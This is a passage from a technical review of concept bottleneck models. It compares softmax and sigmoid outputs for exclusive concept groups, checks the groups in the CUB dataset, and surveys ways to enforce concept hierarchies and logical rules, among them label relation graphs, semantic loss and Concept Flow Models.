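The derivation of the softmax suggests a reply: condition the independent outputs on the rule. If both lamps have probability ½, conditioning gives one third each to "only red", "only green" and "neither", and other starting values can produce any other split among the three. Van Krieken and colleagues consider this reply and answer that the usual loss trains the unconditioned outputs, so it still drives one of them to zero. Their answer doesn't apply to CREAM, where the model outputs the conditioned distribution and the concept labels train it directly.

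Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, dispute the diagnosis. They built the traffic light from handwritten digits, using 1 for a lamp that is on and 0 for one that is off. They trained two sigmoid networks on 3,200 pairs, labelled only by whether they obeyed the rule. The networks learned to recognise both lamps correctly. When the researchers left out the pairs that broke the rule, as the loss in the 2024 paper does, the networks predicted "both off" for every picture. The researchers concluded that the missing negative examples had caused the bias.

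A single softmax over the four lamp combinations did worse in their experiment. For every pair that obeyed the rule, it favoured the same one of the three permitted combinations, whatever the picture showed. This is a known winner-take-all effect. When training accepts several outputs as correct, each update increases the lead of the one that started with the highest probability.

In reply, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, chose a task whose training data allow two readings. The network sees two digits, each 0 or 1, and learns only whether they differ. A network that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 still gets every answer right. All 20 runs with independent outputs solved the task, but 11 learned the swapped digits with high confidence. A well-calibrated model would split its probability between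 "0 then 1" and "1 then 0", which the proof above shows independent outputs can't do. A softmax over the four combinations did achieve this split when trained with a loss that rewards spreading probability evenly over the valid combinations. The traffic light task with negative examples has no second reading, so in their view it could not have revealed the problem.

Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires are right that independent outputs can learn the correct concepts from a well-posed task. Their experiment is about how the outputs learn, so it does not affect the proof about what the outputs can express.

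Much of the dispute doesn't apply to concept bottleneck models. Concept labels identify each digit, so training doesn't favor the swapped reading. They also mark one concept per group as correct, so the winner-take-all effect doesn't arise. Ambiguous pictures remain a problem. Van Krieken and colleagues accept that independent outputs can express the truth when the input fully determines the concepts. They give a self-driving car with a partly blocked view as an example where it doesn't.

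### Where an exclusive group breaks down

A softmax over the listed values cannot show that none of them applies, because adding the same number to every logit leaves its output unchanged. If the logits in the example fall by 6, to −4, −5 and −7, every sigmoid drops below 0.02, which clearly suggests that the picture shows none of the three. The softmax still returns 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. The extra 1 in the denominator acts as a fourth concept, "none", whose logit is always 0, and the model then gives "none" a probability of 97%. A designer who has examples of "none of these" can make it a real concept with a trainable logit.

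A downy woodpecker has black wings with white spots. If annotators have marked both colours, separate sigmoids can output 1 for each. A softmax can do no better than 0.5 for each, so its loss can't fall below 2 ln 2, or about 1.39. A blurred wing that is either all black or all white should also get 0.5 for each colour. A user who sees these values can't tell whether the wing has two colours or the model is unsure which one it has.

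When a branch covers a bird's legs, the right output depends on whether a concept such as "black legs" describes the bird or the photograph. A softmax over leg colours is correct if the concept describes the bird, because the legs have a colour even when hidden. If it describes the photograph, every leg colour is false and the group is no longer exhaustive.

CUB's usual labels describe the species. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) points out that some photographs are therefore labeled with concepts that nobody can see in them. For an experiment in which people relied on the model's concepts, its authors kept only photographs that showed every relevant body part. According to *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026), the dataset records whether each of 15 body parts is visible, so a designer could also handle hidden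 parts in the model by adding a "not visible" value or leaving them out of the loss.

Researchers often drop rare concepts because the model has too few examples to learn them. If the dropped concepts are values in a mutually exclusive group, the remaining values are still mutually exclusive, but they are no longer exhaustive, because an item whose true value was dropped now has none.

### Do CUB's groups hold up?

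Kalampalikis and colleagues infer that CUB's concepts form 27 mutually exclusive groups because the concepts come from properties with several categories, but they do not report checking this against the labels. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) counts 28 groups for the same 112 concepts. The higher number looks right, since that paper also builds a smaller dataset from seven groups, which it describes as a quarter of the total. If the groups are exclusive, the extra group lowers the minimum score of a model that always answers "false" only from 76% to 75%.

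Whether wing colours are mutually exclusive depends on how people labelled the photographs. Koh and colleagues took a majority vote separately for each value. If more than half of the crow photographs were marked "black wings", they gave every crow photograph that label. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) describes the same procedure. Two colours could not both exceed 50% if each photograph had at most one wing colour marked, but they could if annotators were allowed to mark more than one. The dataset's wing patterns include "multi-coloured", so some wings have more than one colour. Exclusion then holds only if annotators marked a single main colour.

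Majority voting can also leave a species with no value for an attribute such as wing colour. If 40% of a species' photographs are labelled as having brown wings, 35% black and 25% grey, no colour has a majority. This can easily happen because each annotation came from a single crowdworker without expert knowledge. Koh and colleagues note that one worker might call a belly red where another would call it rufous.

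Filtering out the rare values does more damage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) lists the concepts that survived, and several groups have obvious gaps:

| Group | Surviving values | A CUB bird left out |
|---|---|---|
| Primary colour | Brown, grey, yellow, black, white, buff | Cardinal (red) |
| Size | Very small, small, medium | White pelican |
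| Body shape | Duck-like, perching-like | Ruby-throated hummingbird |

The softmax probabilities for each of these birds must still sum to 1. For the cardinal, the softmax can spread the probability over six colours so that none reaches 0.5, but then the output looks like uncertainty about the colour. For the hummingbird, there are only two shapes, so at least one gets 0.5 or more.

Some groups have only one value left. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) breaks the concepts down by body part and lists black as the only eye colour, notched as the only tail shape and solid as the only belly pattern. A softmax over one concept divides exp(s) by itself, so it always outputs 1 and the logit receives no gradient. *DiConStruct* (2024) gives black eyes a prevalence of 83.75% in CUB, so a constant 1 would be wrong for about one bird in six.

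So CUB's groups are not exhaustive, and it is plausible but unproven that they are exclusive. Anyone with the processed labels could check this by counting the true values in each group for each of the 200 species, 5,600 counts in all. A count of zero would show that the group isn't exhaustive for that species, and a count above one would show that it isn't exclusive.

If none of the counts is two, a softmax with an added 1 in the denominator suits this dataset better than the ordinary softmax, because it allows the cardinal to have no listed colour. For a group with a single concept, it becomes exp(s) / (1 + exp(s)), which is the sigmoid, so black eyes would need no special treatment.

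The accuracy figures are consistent with a poor fit but don't prove one. In the comparison by Kalampalikis and colleagues, CREAM predicts CUB's concepts with 86.83% accuracy, which is better than the plain model but worse than the stochastic model of Vandenhirtz and colleagues (90.28%) and an autoregressive model (94.15%). Neither of those two models applies a softmax to the groups, but they also differ from CREAM in other ways, including their use of hard concepts, and both were worse at predicting the species. Testing CREAM with sigmoids on CUB would isolate the effect of the softmax, but the direct comparison of the two functions covers only Fashion-MNIST.

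### When to use a sigmoid

Separate sigmoids are the right choice for concepts that can be true together, such as the seven facial attributes from CelebA. A person can have arched eyebrows, rosy cheeks and a double chin at the same time.

Sigmoids are also the safer choice when the expert isn't sure that a group is exclusive. They can learn exclusion from the labels if it holds, as the loss formula shows, but a softmax can't learn from any amount of data that two of its concepts are sometimes true together.

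When the concepts in a group really are mutually exclusive, sigmoids can still give them contradictory scores on unclear pictures, where a user most needs to trust the concepts. If the expert is sure that the concepts exclude each other but unsure whether they cover every case, adding 1 to the softmax denominator prevents these contradictions without forcing the model to assign one of the concepts to every picture.

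### Separate groups remain independent

A softmax links the concepts within a group, but it does nothing to link one group to another. Chen and Zhao (2026), in *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, make the structure explicit. They call a property such as colour an attribute and its possible values concepts. Their network predicts one distribution per attribute, and the probability of a full description is the product

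P(a₁ | x) · P(a₂ | x) · … · P(a_K | x),

where a₁ to a_K are the values of the K attributes. This is the plain model's independence assumption again, with whole groups in place of single concepts. Chen and Zhao add a separate component to represent how the attributes depend on one another.

The eight concepts in the garment taxonomy can be combined in 256 ways. A softmax over each of the two groups cuts these to 2 × 6 = 12, but half of those are still impossible because they pair Clothes with a type of goods or Goods with a type of clothing.

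For the picture that could be a shirt or a bag, separate sigmoids give 0.5 to each of Clothes, Goods, Tops and Accessories. Only 12.5% of the probability falls on the two correct descriptions. With two softmaxes, the share rises to 50%, and the other half goes to the impossible combinations "Clothes and Accessories" and "Goods and Tops".

The same problem arises when leaves hide a bird's head, leaving the colours of both its crown and its forehead uncertain. If separate softmaxes for the crown and forehead each give 50% to black and 50% to yellow, together they give 25% to a black crown with a yellow forehead, even if the two colours match in every species that the bird could be.

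A single softmax over all the permitted combinations would remove the contradictions. It needs only six outputs for the garments, but 2ⁿ for n unrestricted concepts, which is far too many when n is 112. In CUB, all birds of a species share the same concept labels, so at most 200 combinations occur. But a softmax over those would be almost a species classifier, and the concepts would no longer be an intermediate step. A more practical approach for the garments is to make the probability of Tops depend on the probability of Clothes, as the hierarchy requires.

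## Concept hierarchies

Subsumption ties a narrow concept, the child, to a broader one, the parent. Since every top is an item of clothing, a picture can't be more likely to show a top than to show clothing:

P(Tops) ≤ P(Clothes)

Predictions are coherent if they satisfy this inequality for every parent-child pair. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2020), in *Coherent Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification Networks*, require the scores themselves to satisfy it, so that the predicted labels respect the hierarchy at any threshold. If a model gives Tops 0.8 and Clothes 0.6, a threshold of 0.5 accepts both, but a threshold of 0.7 accepts Tops and rejects Clothes, even though all tops are clothes.

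Applying a separate softmax at each level can still produce predictions that contradict each other across levels, because each softmax is normalized independently. For example, a model can assign 0.1 to Clothes and 0.9 to Goods while assigning 0.8 to Tops, a type of Clothes. CREAM's mask doesn't prevent this either, because it allows Clothes to influence Tops but doesn't require it to.

Coherent probabilities can still be impossible. The four types of clothing are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities can't add up to more than that of Clothes. If Clothes has a probability of 0.5 and Tops and Dresses have 0.4 each, neither exceeds Clothes, as coherence requires, but together they add up to 0.8.

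### Multiplying down the tree

The lower softmax can compute conditional probabilities instead. If P(Clothes) is 0.7 and P(Tops | Clothes) is 0.6, then

P(Tops) = 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42.

The other 0.28 goes to Bottoms, Dresses and Outers. No factor is greater than 1, so a child can't exceed its parent at any depth.

The garments need three softmaxes: one over Clothes and Goods, one over the four types of clothing and one over the two types of goods. Splitting the narrow concepts into two groups no longer risks labelling a picture as both a top and a shoe, because Tops gets only a share of the probability of Clothes, and Shoes only a share of the probability of Goods. For the blurred picture that could be a shirt or a bag, the model can give Clothes and Goods 0.5 each, then assign the first half to Tops and the second to Accessories. The two correct descriptions then have all the probability, whereas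 two unconnected softmaxes gave them half.

The training loss is a sum of one term per level, so −ln 0.42 = −ln 0.7 − ln 0.6 ≈ 0.36 + 0.51. A picture of a top therefore trains the softmax over types of clothing but not the one over types of goods. Training doesn't constrain P(Shoes | Goods) for a shirt, and it could be 0.99. An interface should display the product of the probabilities along the path from the root, not this conditional probability alone.

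### Computing parents from children

Shkodrani and colleagues work upwards instead, from children to parent. With softmax outputs, Tops 0.42, Bottoms 0.08, Dresses 0.15 and Outers 0.05 add up to 0.70 for Clothes. With sigmoids, they take the union, the probability that at least one child is true. Their formula for it has a number of terms that grows exponentially, but for independent outputs the union equals

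1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_k),

which takes about one multiplication per child. The union can mislead in large families. A hundred children at 0.05 each give the parent 0.99, although no child is likely.

Shkodrani and colleagues also train on the derived parents, with a weight for each level. On iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs, putting 70% of the weight on the lowest level reduced the error rate from 46.60% to 44.55%. Putting 90% on the higher levels raised the error rate to 49.14% but made the mistakes milder, as the average distance in the hierarchy between a wrong answer and the right one fell from 2.49 to 2.27.

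Sums and unions both assume that the listed children cover the parent completely. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz avoid this assumption by giving the parent its own score and raising it only when a descendant scores higher. If h is the network's raw score, the output for a concept is the maximum of h over that concept and its descendants. With h = 0.3 for Clothes and 0.8 for Tops, the output for Clothes is 0.8. A parent can still score higher than all its children, so the model can recognise a garment of an unlisted type.

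The training loss has to change too. Suppose a model has only two concepts, Clothes and its child Tops, and scores a picture of a dress 0.3 for Tops and 0.1 for Clothes. Taking the maximum raises Clothes to 0.3. Under ordinary binary cross-entropy, the slope of the loss is then −1.9 for Tops and 0 for Clothes, so training makes the model more confident that the dress is a top. The modified loss counts a child's score toward its parent's only if the child is present. The slopes become +1.4 for Tops and −10 for Clothes, so training lowers Tops and raises Clothes. The problem with ordinary cross-entropy is worse in deeper hierarchies. If a false concept scores higher than ten true ancestors, training pushes its score up until it reaches about 0.91.

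This model beat four earlier ones on 17 of 20 benchmark datasets. Sixteen of the 20 are about gene functions. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz also tested the model's parts separately on eight of the datasets. The average score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.225 when they repaired a network's predictions after training, 0.237 with the maximum built in and 0.241 with the modified loss as well, so most of the gain came from building in the maximum. These networks predict labels directly, so the results don't show what the method would do for a concept layer.

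The maximum also ignores exclusion. With raw scores of 0.9 for Goods, 0.1 for Clothes and 0.8 for Tops, it raises Clothes to 0.8. The predictions are then coherent with the hierarchy, but they give the same item a high probability of being both Clothes and Goods.

### Label relation graphs

Deng, Ding and colleagues (2014), in *Large-Scale Object Classification using Label Relation Graphs*, handle subsumption and exclusion together. An expert draws an arrow for subsumption, a plain line for exclusion, and nothing between concepts that may occur in any combination. The model then applies the method that turned sigmoids into a softmax, ruling out the impossible combinations and rescaling the rest:

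P(c) = exp(Σᵢ cᵢsᵢ) / Z if c breaks no relation, and 0 otherwise.

Z is the sum of the exponentials over the permitted combinations. If the concepts are all mutually exclusive, the result is the softmax with an extra 1 in the denominator. If the graph has no edges, the result is a set of independent sigmoids.

Take Clothes, Goods, Tops and Shoes with sigmoid values of 0.1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. For each concept, exp(s) equals the odds p / (1 − p), which gives 1/9, 9, 4 and 1/4. The graph permits five combinations:

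| Combination | Product of the odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None of the four | 1 | 0.08 |
| Clothes only | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Goods only | 9 | 0.70 |
| Clothes and Tops | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Goods and Shoes | 2.25 | 0.18 |

Adding up the rows in which a concept is true gives its new probability:

| Concept | Separate sigmoids | Maximum | Label graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothes | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
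| Goods | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Tops | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Shoes | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

Tops can be true only together with Clothes and without Goods, so the strong evidence for Goods outweighs the evidence for a top.

"Goods only" remains possible because the graph cannot express that a group is exhaustive. Ding, Deng and colleagues (2015), in *Probabilistic Label Relation Graphs with Ising Models*, point out this limitation and add a variable that always selects exactly one concept from a group. For relations that usually hold but have exceptions, they also replace the zero for a forbidden combination with a number between 0 and 1. The drawback is that the model usually has to approximate its probabilities.

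With strict relations, the calculation often takes little computation. A tree of n concepts whose siblings exclude one another permits only n + 1 combinations, so the eight garment concepts have nine. For the much larger graph in Deng and colleagues' main experiment, the calculation took six times as many operations as a softmax, which is negligible compared with the computation in the image network.

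That experiment used ImageNet, with 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The hierarchy came from WordNet, a database of English words and their relations. WordNet doesn't record exclusions, so Deng and colleagues assumed that two labels exclude each other unless they share a descendant. They then replaced many training labels with the parent, so that some huskies were marked only "dog", and tested whether the models could still name the exact class:

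| Training images with only the parent label | Softmax, exact labels only | Softmax, all labels exclusive | Independent sigmoids | Label graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.5% | 56.4% | 21.0% | 58.2% |
| 90% | 26.2% | 52.9% | 9.3% | 55.3% |
| 99% | 2.5% | 41.5% | 1.0% | 41.5% |

The graph makes good use of vague labels, but this may not be due to correct relations. The model in the second column wrongly treats "dog" and "husky" as mutually exclusive, yet it comes within 2.4 points of the graph at 90% and matches it at 99%.

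### Concept Flow Models

The garment taxonomy arranges concepts in a hierarchy. Two models from 2026 instead build a hierarchy of labels and attach concepts to its levels.

*Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) replaces the single concept layer with a decision tree whose leaves are the labels. Each branching point has its own short list of concepts. CLIP measures how well the image matches each concept, trained weights turn these similarities into scores, and a softmax gives the probability of each branch. The model multiplies the probabilities along the path to a label to get that label's probability. To recognise a cat, it first separates animals from vehicles with concepts such as "fur texture", then uses "pointed ears" and "whisker pads" to rule out frogs, birds and deer. For the same cat, a model with a single concept layer also activated "side doors".

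These products would be coherent, but the model then multiplies each label's result by a trained factor. For example, if a branch has a value of 0.42, a label receives 99% of it, and the factor is 1.2, the label ends up at 0.50, which is higher than the branch. Removing the factor lowered accuracy by 3.7 points on a dataset of human actions.

The program builds the tree without an expert. It averages CLIP's image vectors for each class, merges the most similar classes step by step and prunes the weakest divisions. Language models name the branches and supply the concepts. On CUB, this tree reached 65.79%, compared with 60.44% for a random tree and 66.24% for one built from a trained classifier's weights. Wang and Paschke did not test an ornithologist's taxonomy, which would have shown whether expert knowledge improves on clustering.

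Wang and Paschke's main claim concerns leakage, which lets a flat model classify images using phrases that have nothing to do with them. This can happen because CLIP describes an image with d = 512 numbers, and comparing that description with d random phrases generally preserves all the information in it. Assuming that a linear classifier can separate the classes from CLIP's image vectors, they claim that a flat model with random concepts needs on the order of d concepts to keep the classes separable, while a tree with m branching points needs on the order of d at each, or m × d in total. The claim about flat models is sound, because d independent comparisons determine the vector. Wang and Paschke support the claim about trees with an informal argument rather than a proof, and it may be too strong, since a branching point with two easily separated branches could need far fewer concepts.

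They tested random phrases on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, using a tree with four branching points:

| Random concepts in total | Flat model | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 63.46% | 30.11% |
| 64 | 89.78% | 75.95% |
| 512 | 92.63% | 90.39% |

The factor of m fits the data well. When each branching point had as many phrases as the whole flat model, the tree and the flat model were about equally accurate. But neither needed close to 512 phrases per layer. With 512 phrases in total, or about 128 at each branching point, the tree did nearly as well as it did with 60 meaningful concepts (91.59%). Leakage therefore takes more phrases in a tree, but a long concept list can still supply enough of them.

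With meaningful concepts, the tree matched flat models while using far fewer concepts per class. On CUB it reached 65.68% accuracy with about 109 concepts, while LaBo, a flat model that also takes its concepts from a language model, reached 65.13% with 358. When Wang and Paschke substituted random phrases on ImageNet, accuracy fell only from 72.88% to 69.61%, so most of the accuracy didn't depend on what the concepts meant. A readable path can also include irrelevant concepts. The model correctly recognised the weightlifting exercise "clean and jerk", but it activated the concept "child-sized cleaning tool" on the way.

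### HIL-CBM

*Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) introduces HIL-CBM, a model designed to give explanations that run from general to specific. It has two concept layers that use the same image features. General concepts predict a broad class such as "dog", and specific ones predict a narrow class such as "Tibetan mastiff". Neither classifier receives the other's prediction. One extra loss encourages both concept layers to rely on the same part of the image, and another trains the two classifiers jointly to follow a path in the taxonomy.

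CIFAR-100 comes with broad classes for its 100 labels. For the other datasets, GPT-4 grouped the labels, sorting 1,000 ImageNet classes into 61 groups and 200 bird species into 70. So neither HIL-CBM nor the Concept Flow Model was tested with a hierarchy from a domain expert, and the Hierarchical Concept Memory Reasoner learns its own. Xie and colleagues stop one level above the labels because the concepts for a class like "animal", such as "breathes", are hard to see in a photograph. A class like "goods" may have the same problem, because bags and shoes don't look much alike.

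Since the two classifiers are separate, they can contradict each other:

| | CUB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow class is correct | 75.35% | 75.54% |
| Broad class is correct | 83.08% | 81.50% |
| The two predictions agree | 89.64% | 84.40% |
| Narrow prediction lies in the correct broad class | 84.32% | 87.77% |

With the taxonomy loss, the specific and broad class predictions are incompatible for about one ImageNet picture in six. Without it, they agreed on 80.75% of pictures, so the loss helps only a little. This may be because its formula favors high scores for the two correct classes but doesn't penalize inconsistent mistakes more than consistent ones. For a picture of a golden retriever, predicting "tabby" and "cat" can give the same loss as predicting "tabby" and "bird".

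A simpler design would predict the narrow class and look up the broad class it belongs to. The two predictions would then always agree, and broad-class accuracy would rise by 1.2 points on CUB and 6.3 on ImageNet. But the general concepts would no longer produce the broad prediction, so they couldn't explain it.

Xie and colleagues attribute HIL-CBM's advantage over LF-CBM, a flat model, to the hierarchy in HIL-CBM. LF-CBM reached 71.95% on ImageNet, and 72.09% with a concept list as long as HIL-CBM's. Without the extra losses and joint training, HIL-CBM reached only 72.03%, so the gain came from training the two levels together, not just from having them.

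Fifty people also rated the explanations for 35 ImageNet pictures. They gave HIL-CBM an average of 3.39 out of 5, and LF-CBM 2.85, for how much the explanations helped them understand the classification. These ratings are evidence that people like explanations at two levels, but not that the explanations describe the model's reasoning accurately.

### Inherited mistakes

One objection to trees is that an early mistake carries over to every later level. If a model commits to one branch at each of four levels and chooses correctly 95% of the time at each level, it reaches the right leaf in about 81% of cases (0.95⁴).

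A model that multiplies probabilities along every path doesn't have to choose one branch at the top level, so it can recover from an early mistake unless it made that mistake confidently. Suppose it gives a shirt 0.55 for Goods and 0.45 for Clothes. If it then splits Goods evenly between Shoes and Accessories and gives Tops 95% of Clothes, Shoes and Accessories get 0.275 each and Tops wins with 0.43. If Clothes had got only 0.1, Tops could not exceed 0.1 and would lose.

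In an example from Wang and Paschke, their model classified a parking meter as a reel. At the second branching point, the model gave 69% to "Everyday Objects & Apparel" and 31% to "Structures & Vehicles". If parking meters belong to "Structures & Vehicles", the model could not have reached the right answer even with complete certainty further down that branch. The split at least shows a user where to look for the error, which a single layer of several hundred concepts doesn't.

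They also measured how much the tree itself lowers accuracy by giving every branching point the full image vector instead of a few concepts. Accuracy was 94.67% on CIFAR-10, against 94.75% for a flat classifier using the same vectors, and the gap was 0.26 points on CUB and 0.79 on human actions. Inherited mistakes therefore lowered accuracy by less than one point in these trees, which are only three or four levels deep. The short concept lists lowered it more, from 93.73% with the full vectors to 85.44% on human actions.

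The other methods spread mistakes differently. Under the maximum constraint, mistakes pass from child to parent concepts, so a false score of 0.8 for Tops means Clothes must also score at least 0.8. In a label graph, evidence passes both up and down the hierarchy, and a strong score at one level can outweigh a weak one at another.

Inheritance is also useful because corrections can spread the same way. If a user sets Goods to 1 in a tree of conditional softmaxes, Clothes and Tops fall to 0 and Shoes rises to P(Shoes | Goods). Xie and colleagues propose a similar method, where a user corrects the broad class and the program then chooses only among the narrow classes inside it. They illustrate this with one picture and don't measure how often it works.

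### Concepts with two parents

WordNet places "dog" under both "canine" and "domestic animal". Conditional softmaxes can't represent this, because they need exactly one path to each concept. With two paths, the probability of "dog" could be 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 through "canine" but 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 through "domestic animal". A softmax over the two parents would also make them mutually exclusive, although a dog is both. Wang and Paschke acknowledge that their fixed tree may not suit tasks with overlapping categories.

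The maximum constraint works unchanged when a concept has more than one parent. A score of 0.8 for "dog" raises the scores of both its parents to at least 0.8. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz applied the constraint to the Gene Ontology, a hierarchy of gene functions in which a class can have several parents. Most of their Gene Ontology datasets had more than 4,000 classes.

A label graph also lets a concept have two parents if they don't exclude each other. Suppose an expert adds "belt bag" to the garments and places it under both Clothes and Accessories. Accessories falls under Goods, which excludes Clothes, so no permitted combination contains a belt bag and the model gives it a probability of 0 for every picture. Deng and colleagues prove that a concept is ruled out only if two of its ancestors exclude each other or it excludes one of its ancestors. A program can check for both before training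 and show the expert which relations conflict. The maximum constraint would not reveal the error, because a high score for "belt bag" would raise the scores for both Clothes and Goods.

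## Logical rules among concepts

A label graph relates concepts two at a time, but some expert knowledge involves three or more. Suppose an expert says that a sleeveless coat is not winter wear, so if Outers and Sleeveless are true, then Winter is false. Any two of these concepts can be true together, as in winter coats, sleeveless coats and sleeveless wool dresses for winter, so an exclusion line between any pair would be wrong. The rule forbids only one of the eight possible combinations, in which all three concepts are true.

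A designer can impose such a rule as a penalty or as a guarantee. A penalty is an extra term in the training loss that grows as the predictions become less likely to obey the rule. It makes violations rarer, but the trained network can still break the rule. A guarantee builds the rule into the output layer, so that the network can't output probabilities that contradict it.

### Semantic loss

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, define a penalty for any rule that combines concepts with "and", "or" and "not":

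semantic loss = −ln P(rule), with P(rule) = Σ_c Πᵢ pᵢ^(cᵢ) · (1 − pᵢ)^(1 − cᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the sigmoid output for concept i, and the sum runs over the combinations c that obey the rule. P(rule) is the probability of getting a permitted combination by drawing each concept independently with its predicted probability. If the sigmoids give 0.9 to Outers, 0.8 to Sleeveless and 0.6 to Winter, all three are true with probability 0.432, so the rule holds with probability 0.568 and the loss is 0.57. For the rule "exactly one", the semantic loss is the extra term in the binary loss, which was 1.40 in the sigmoid example.

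Xu and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor, no other function meets their list of requirements. One requirement is that a stricter rule never has a lower loss, so two ways of writing the same rule must have the same loss. Penalties based on fuzzy logic, which replaces "and" and "or" with arithmetic on scores between 0 and 1, lack this property. For example, if "and" means multiplication and concept A has a score of 0.5, "A and A" has a score of only 0.25.

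The semantic loss doesn't use labels, so it can also train a network on unlabelled pictures. Xu and colleagues tried this on Fashion-MNIST with the rule that each picture belongs to exactly one of the ten classes. With 100 labelled pictures, adding the semantic loss raised accuracy from 69.45% to 86.74%. With labels for the whole training set, it made almost no difference (89.87% without it, 89.81% with it), because a network that fits its labels already satisfies the rule.

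Two harder tests show how far a penalty is from guaranteeing that a network's outputs obey a rule. In the first, the network had to mark the shortest path between two points on a 4-by-4 grid with some connections missing, and the rule required the marked connections to form a path between those points. In the second, it had to rank four types of sushi for a person, and the rule required a valid ranking.

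| Test predictions | Grid, no penalty | Grid, semantic loss | Sushi, no penalty | Sushi, semantic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the rule | 6.99% | 69.89% | 2.72% | 55.28% |
| Entirely correct | 5.62% | 28.51% | 1.01% | 13.59% |
| Individual outputs correct | 85.91% | 83.14% | 75.78% | 72.43% |

The penalty helped a great deal, but three in ten paths and almost half of the rankings still broke their rules. Xu and colleagues chose these rules to be difficult, so a short rule about coats would probably be broken less often, but the penalty can't guarantee that it is always followed.

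Computing the probability that a rule holds directly can require up to 2ᵏ terms for k concepts. Xu and colleagues convert the rule into a circuit of additions and multiplications before training starts, so that computing the probability takes time proportional to the size of the circuit. For the rule "exactly one of n", this reduces the work from order n² to order n. For some rules, the conversion is computationally hard.

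### Restricting the output to permitted combinations

Konstantinov and Utkin (2024), in *Incorporating Expert Rules into Neural Networks in the Framework of Concept-Based Learning*, guarantee that the network gives no probability to combinations of concept values that break a rule. Their program lists every combination and deletes those that break a rule. The network applies a softmax to the remaining combinations, and the probability of a concept is the sum of the probabilities of the combinations in which it is true.

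With only Clothes and Tops, the rule that every top is clothing deletes one of the four combinations. The softmax might give the other three these probabilities:

| Permitted combination | Clothes | Tops | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Clothes only | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Clothes and Tops | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Clothes then gets 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 and Tops gets 0.5. If we plot each prediction as the point (P(Clothes), P(Tops)), the permitted combinations are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The output is a weighted average of these points, so it lies in the triangle between them. A prediction of 0.6 for Clothes and 0.8 for Tops lies outside the triangle, so no weights can produce it. The triangle contains exactly the points where P(Tops) does not exceed P(Clothes), which is the coherence constraint for this pair.

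With more concepts, the triangle becomes a polytope, a flat-faced solid in many dimensions with one corner for each permitted combination. The coat rule gives a cube with one corner cut off, leaving the points whose three probabilities add up to no more than 2. The sigmoid outputs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 add up to 2.3, so they lie outside this shape.

The guarantee covers the probabilities, but rounding them can still break the rule. Suppose the network gives one third each to "sleeveless coat", "winter coat" and "sleeveless winter garment that isn't a coat". The rule permits all three combinations, but "sleeveless", "winter" and "coat" each have a probability of two thirds. Rounding each probability separately makes all three concepts true, which the rule forbids. A model with hard concepts should therefore use the most probable permitted combination.

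The label graph of Deng and colleagues also deletes forbidden combinations, but it scores the rest using one logit per concept. Konstantinov and Utkin give every permitted combination its own logit, so their network can express any distribution over them. This takes much more computation, because the number of combinations doubles with each yes-or-no concept and reaches about a million at 20 concepts. However, the combinations only need to include concepts that appear in a rule, and the network can predict the others separately. If ten of the 112 bird concepts appear in rules, there are at most 1,024 combinations.

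For longer lists of permitted combinations, Konstantinov and Utkin propose describing the polytope by its faces. They rewrite the rules as a set of "or" statements and turn each into an inequality, such as P(A) + P(B) ≤ 1 for "not A or not B". The inequalities aren't equivalent to the rules in general, though the paper presents them as such. If three concepts exclude one another, the pairwise inequalities allow a probability of 0.5 for each, a total of 1.5, when the total can't exceed 1. This version needs less computation but can lose the guarantee that the versions listing the permitted combinations provide.

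Konstantinov and Utkin's experiments are small. In one, they coloured 5,000 handwritten digits white or blue and defined the label by a rule about colour and parity. The network given the rule did better than networks without it when few examples had labels, but all did about equally well once half had labels. As with the semantic loss, the rule mainly made up for missing labels. These networks also treat the label as one more concept instead of computing it from the concepts, and Konstantinov and Utkin leave adapting them to concept bottleneck models for future work.

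The same group also added rules to a method that estimates concepts by counting (Utkin, Konstantinov and Kirpichenko, 2024). *FI-CBL* cuts each training image into patches, compresses them with a neural network and clusters them. If 150 of the 200 patches in a cluster come from images of malignant nodules, a patch in that cluster indicates malignancy with a probability of 75%. For a new image, the method counts the patches that fall into each cluster and combines the counts using Bayes' rule. An expert rule, such as "if the contour has spicules and the nodule contains necrosis, it is malignant", changes the prior and conditional probabilities used in Bayes' rule. Utkin and colleagues report that the method outperforms a CBM when training data are scarce. A user can trace each probability back to patch counts more easily than to a network's weights.

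### Learning the rules instead

Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues (2026), in *LogicCBMs*, let the network find logical combinations itself. Their LogicCBM inserts a layer of logic units between the concepts and the labels. Each unit takes two concepts and computes all 16 logical operations on two inputs, in versions that accept scores between 0 and 1. For scores a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, three of them are:

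- "a and b": ab = 0.18
- "a or b, but not both": a + b − 2ab = 0.74
- "a implies b": 1 − a + ab = 0.28

Each unit has 16 learned weights that add up to 1. The unit multiplies each result by its weight and outputs the largest product, and a linear layer computes the labels from these outputs. The units are meant to represent relations that a linear layer can't, such as an arctic fox having white or brown fur depending on the conditions, but not both.

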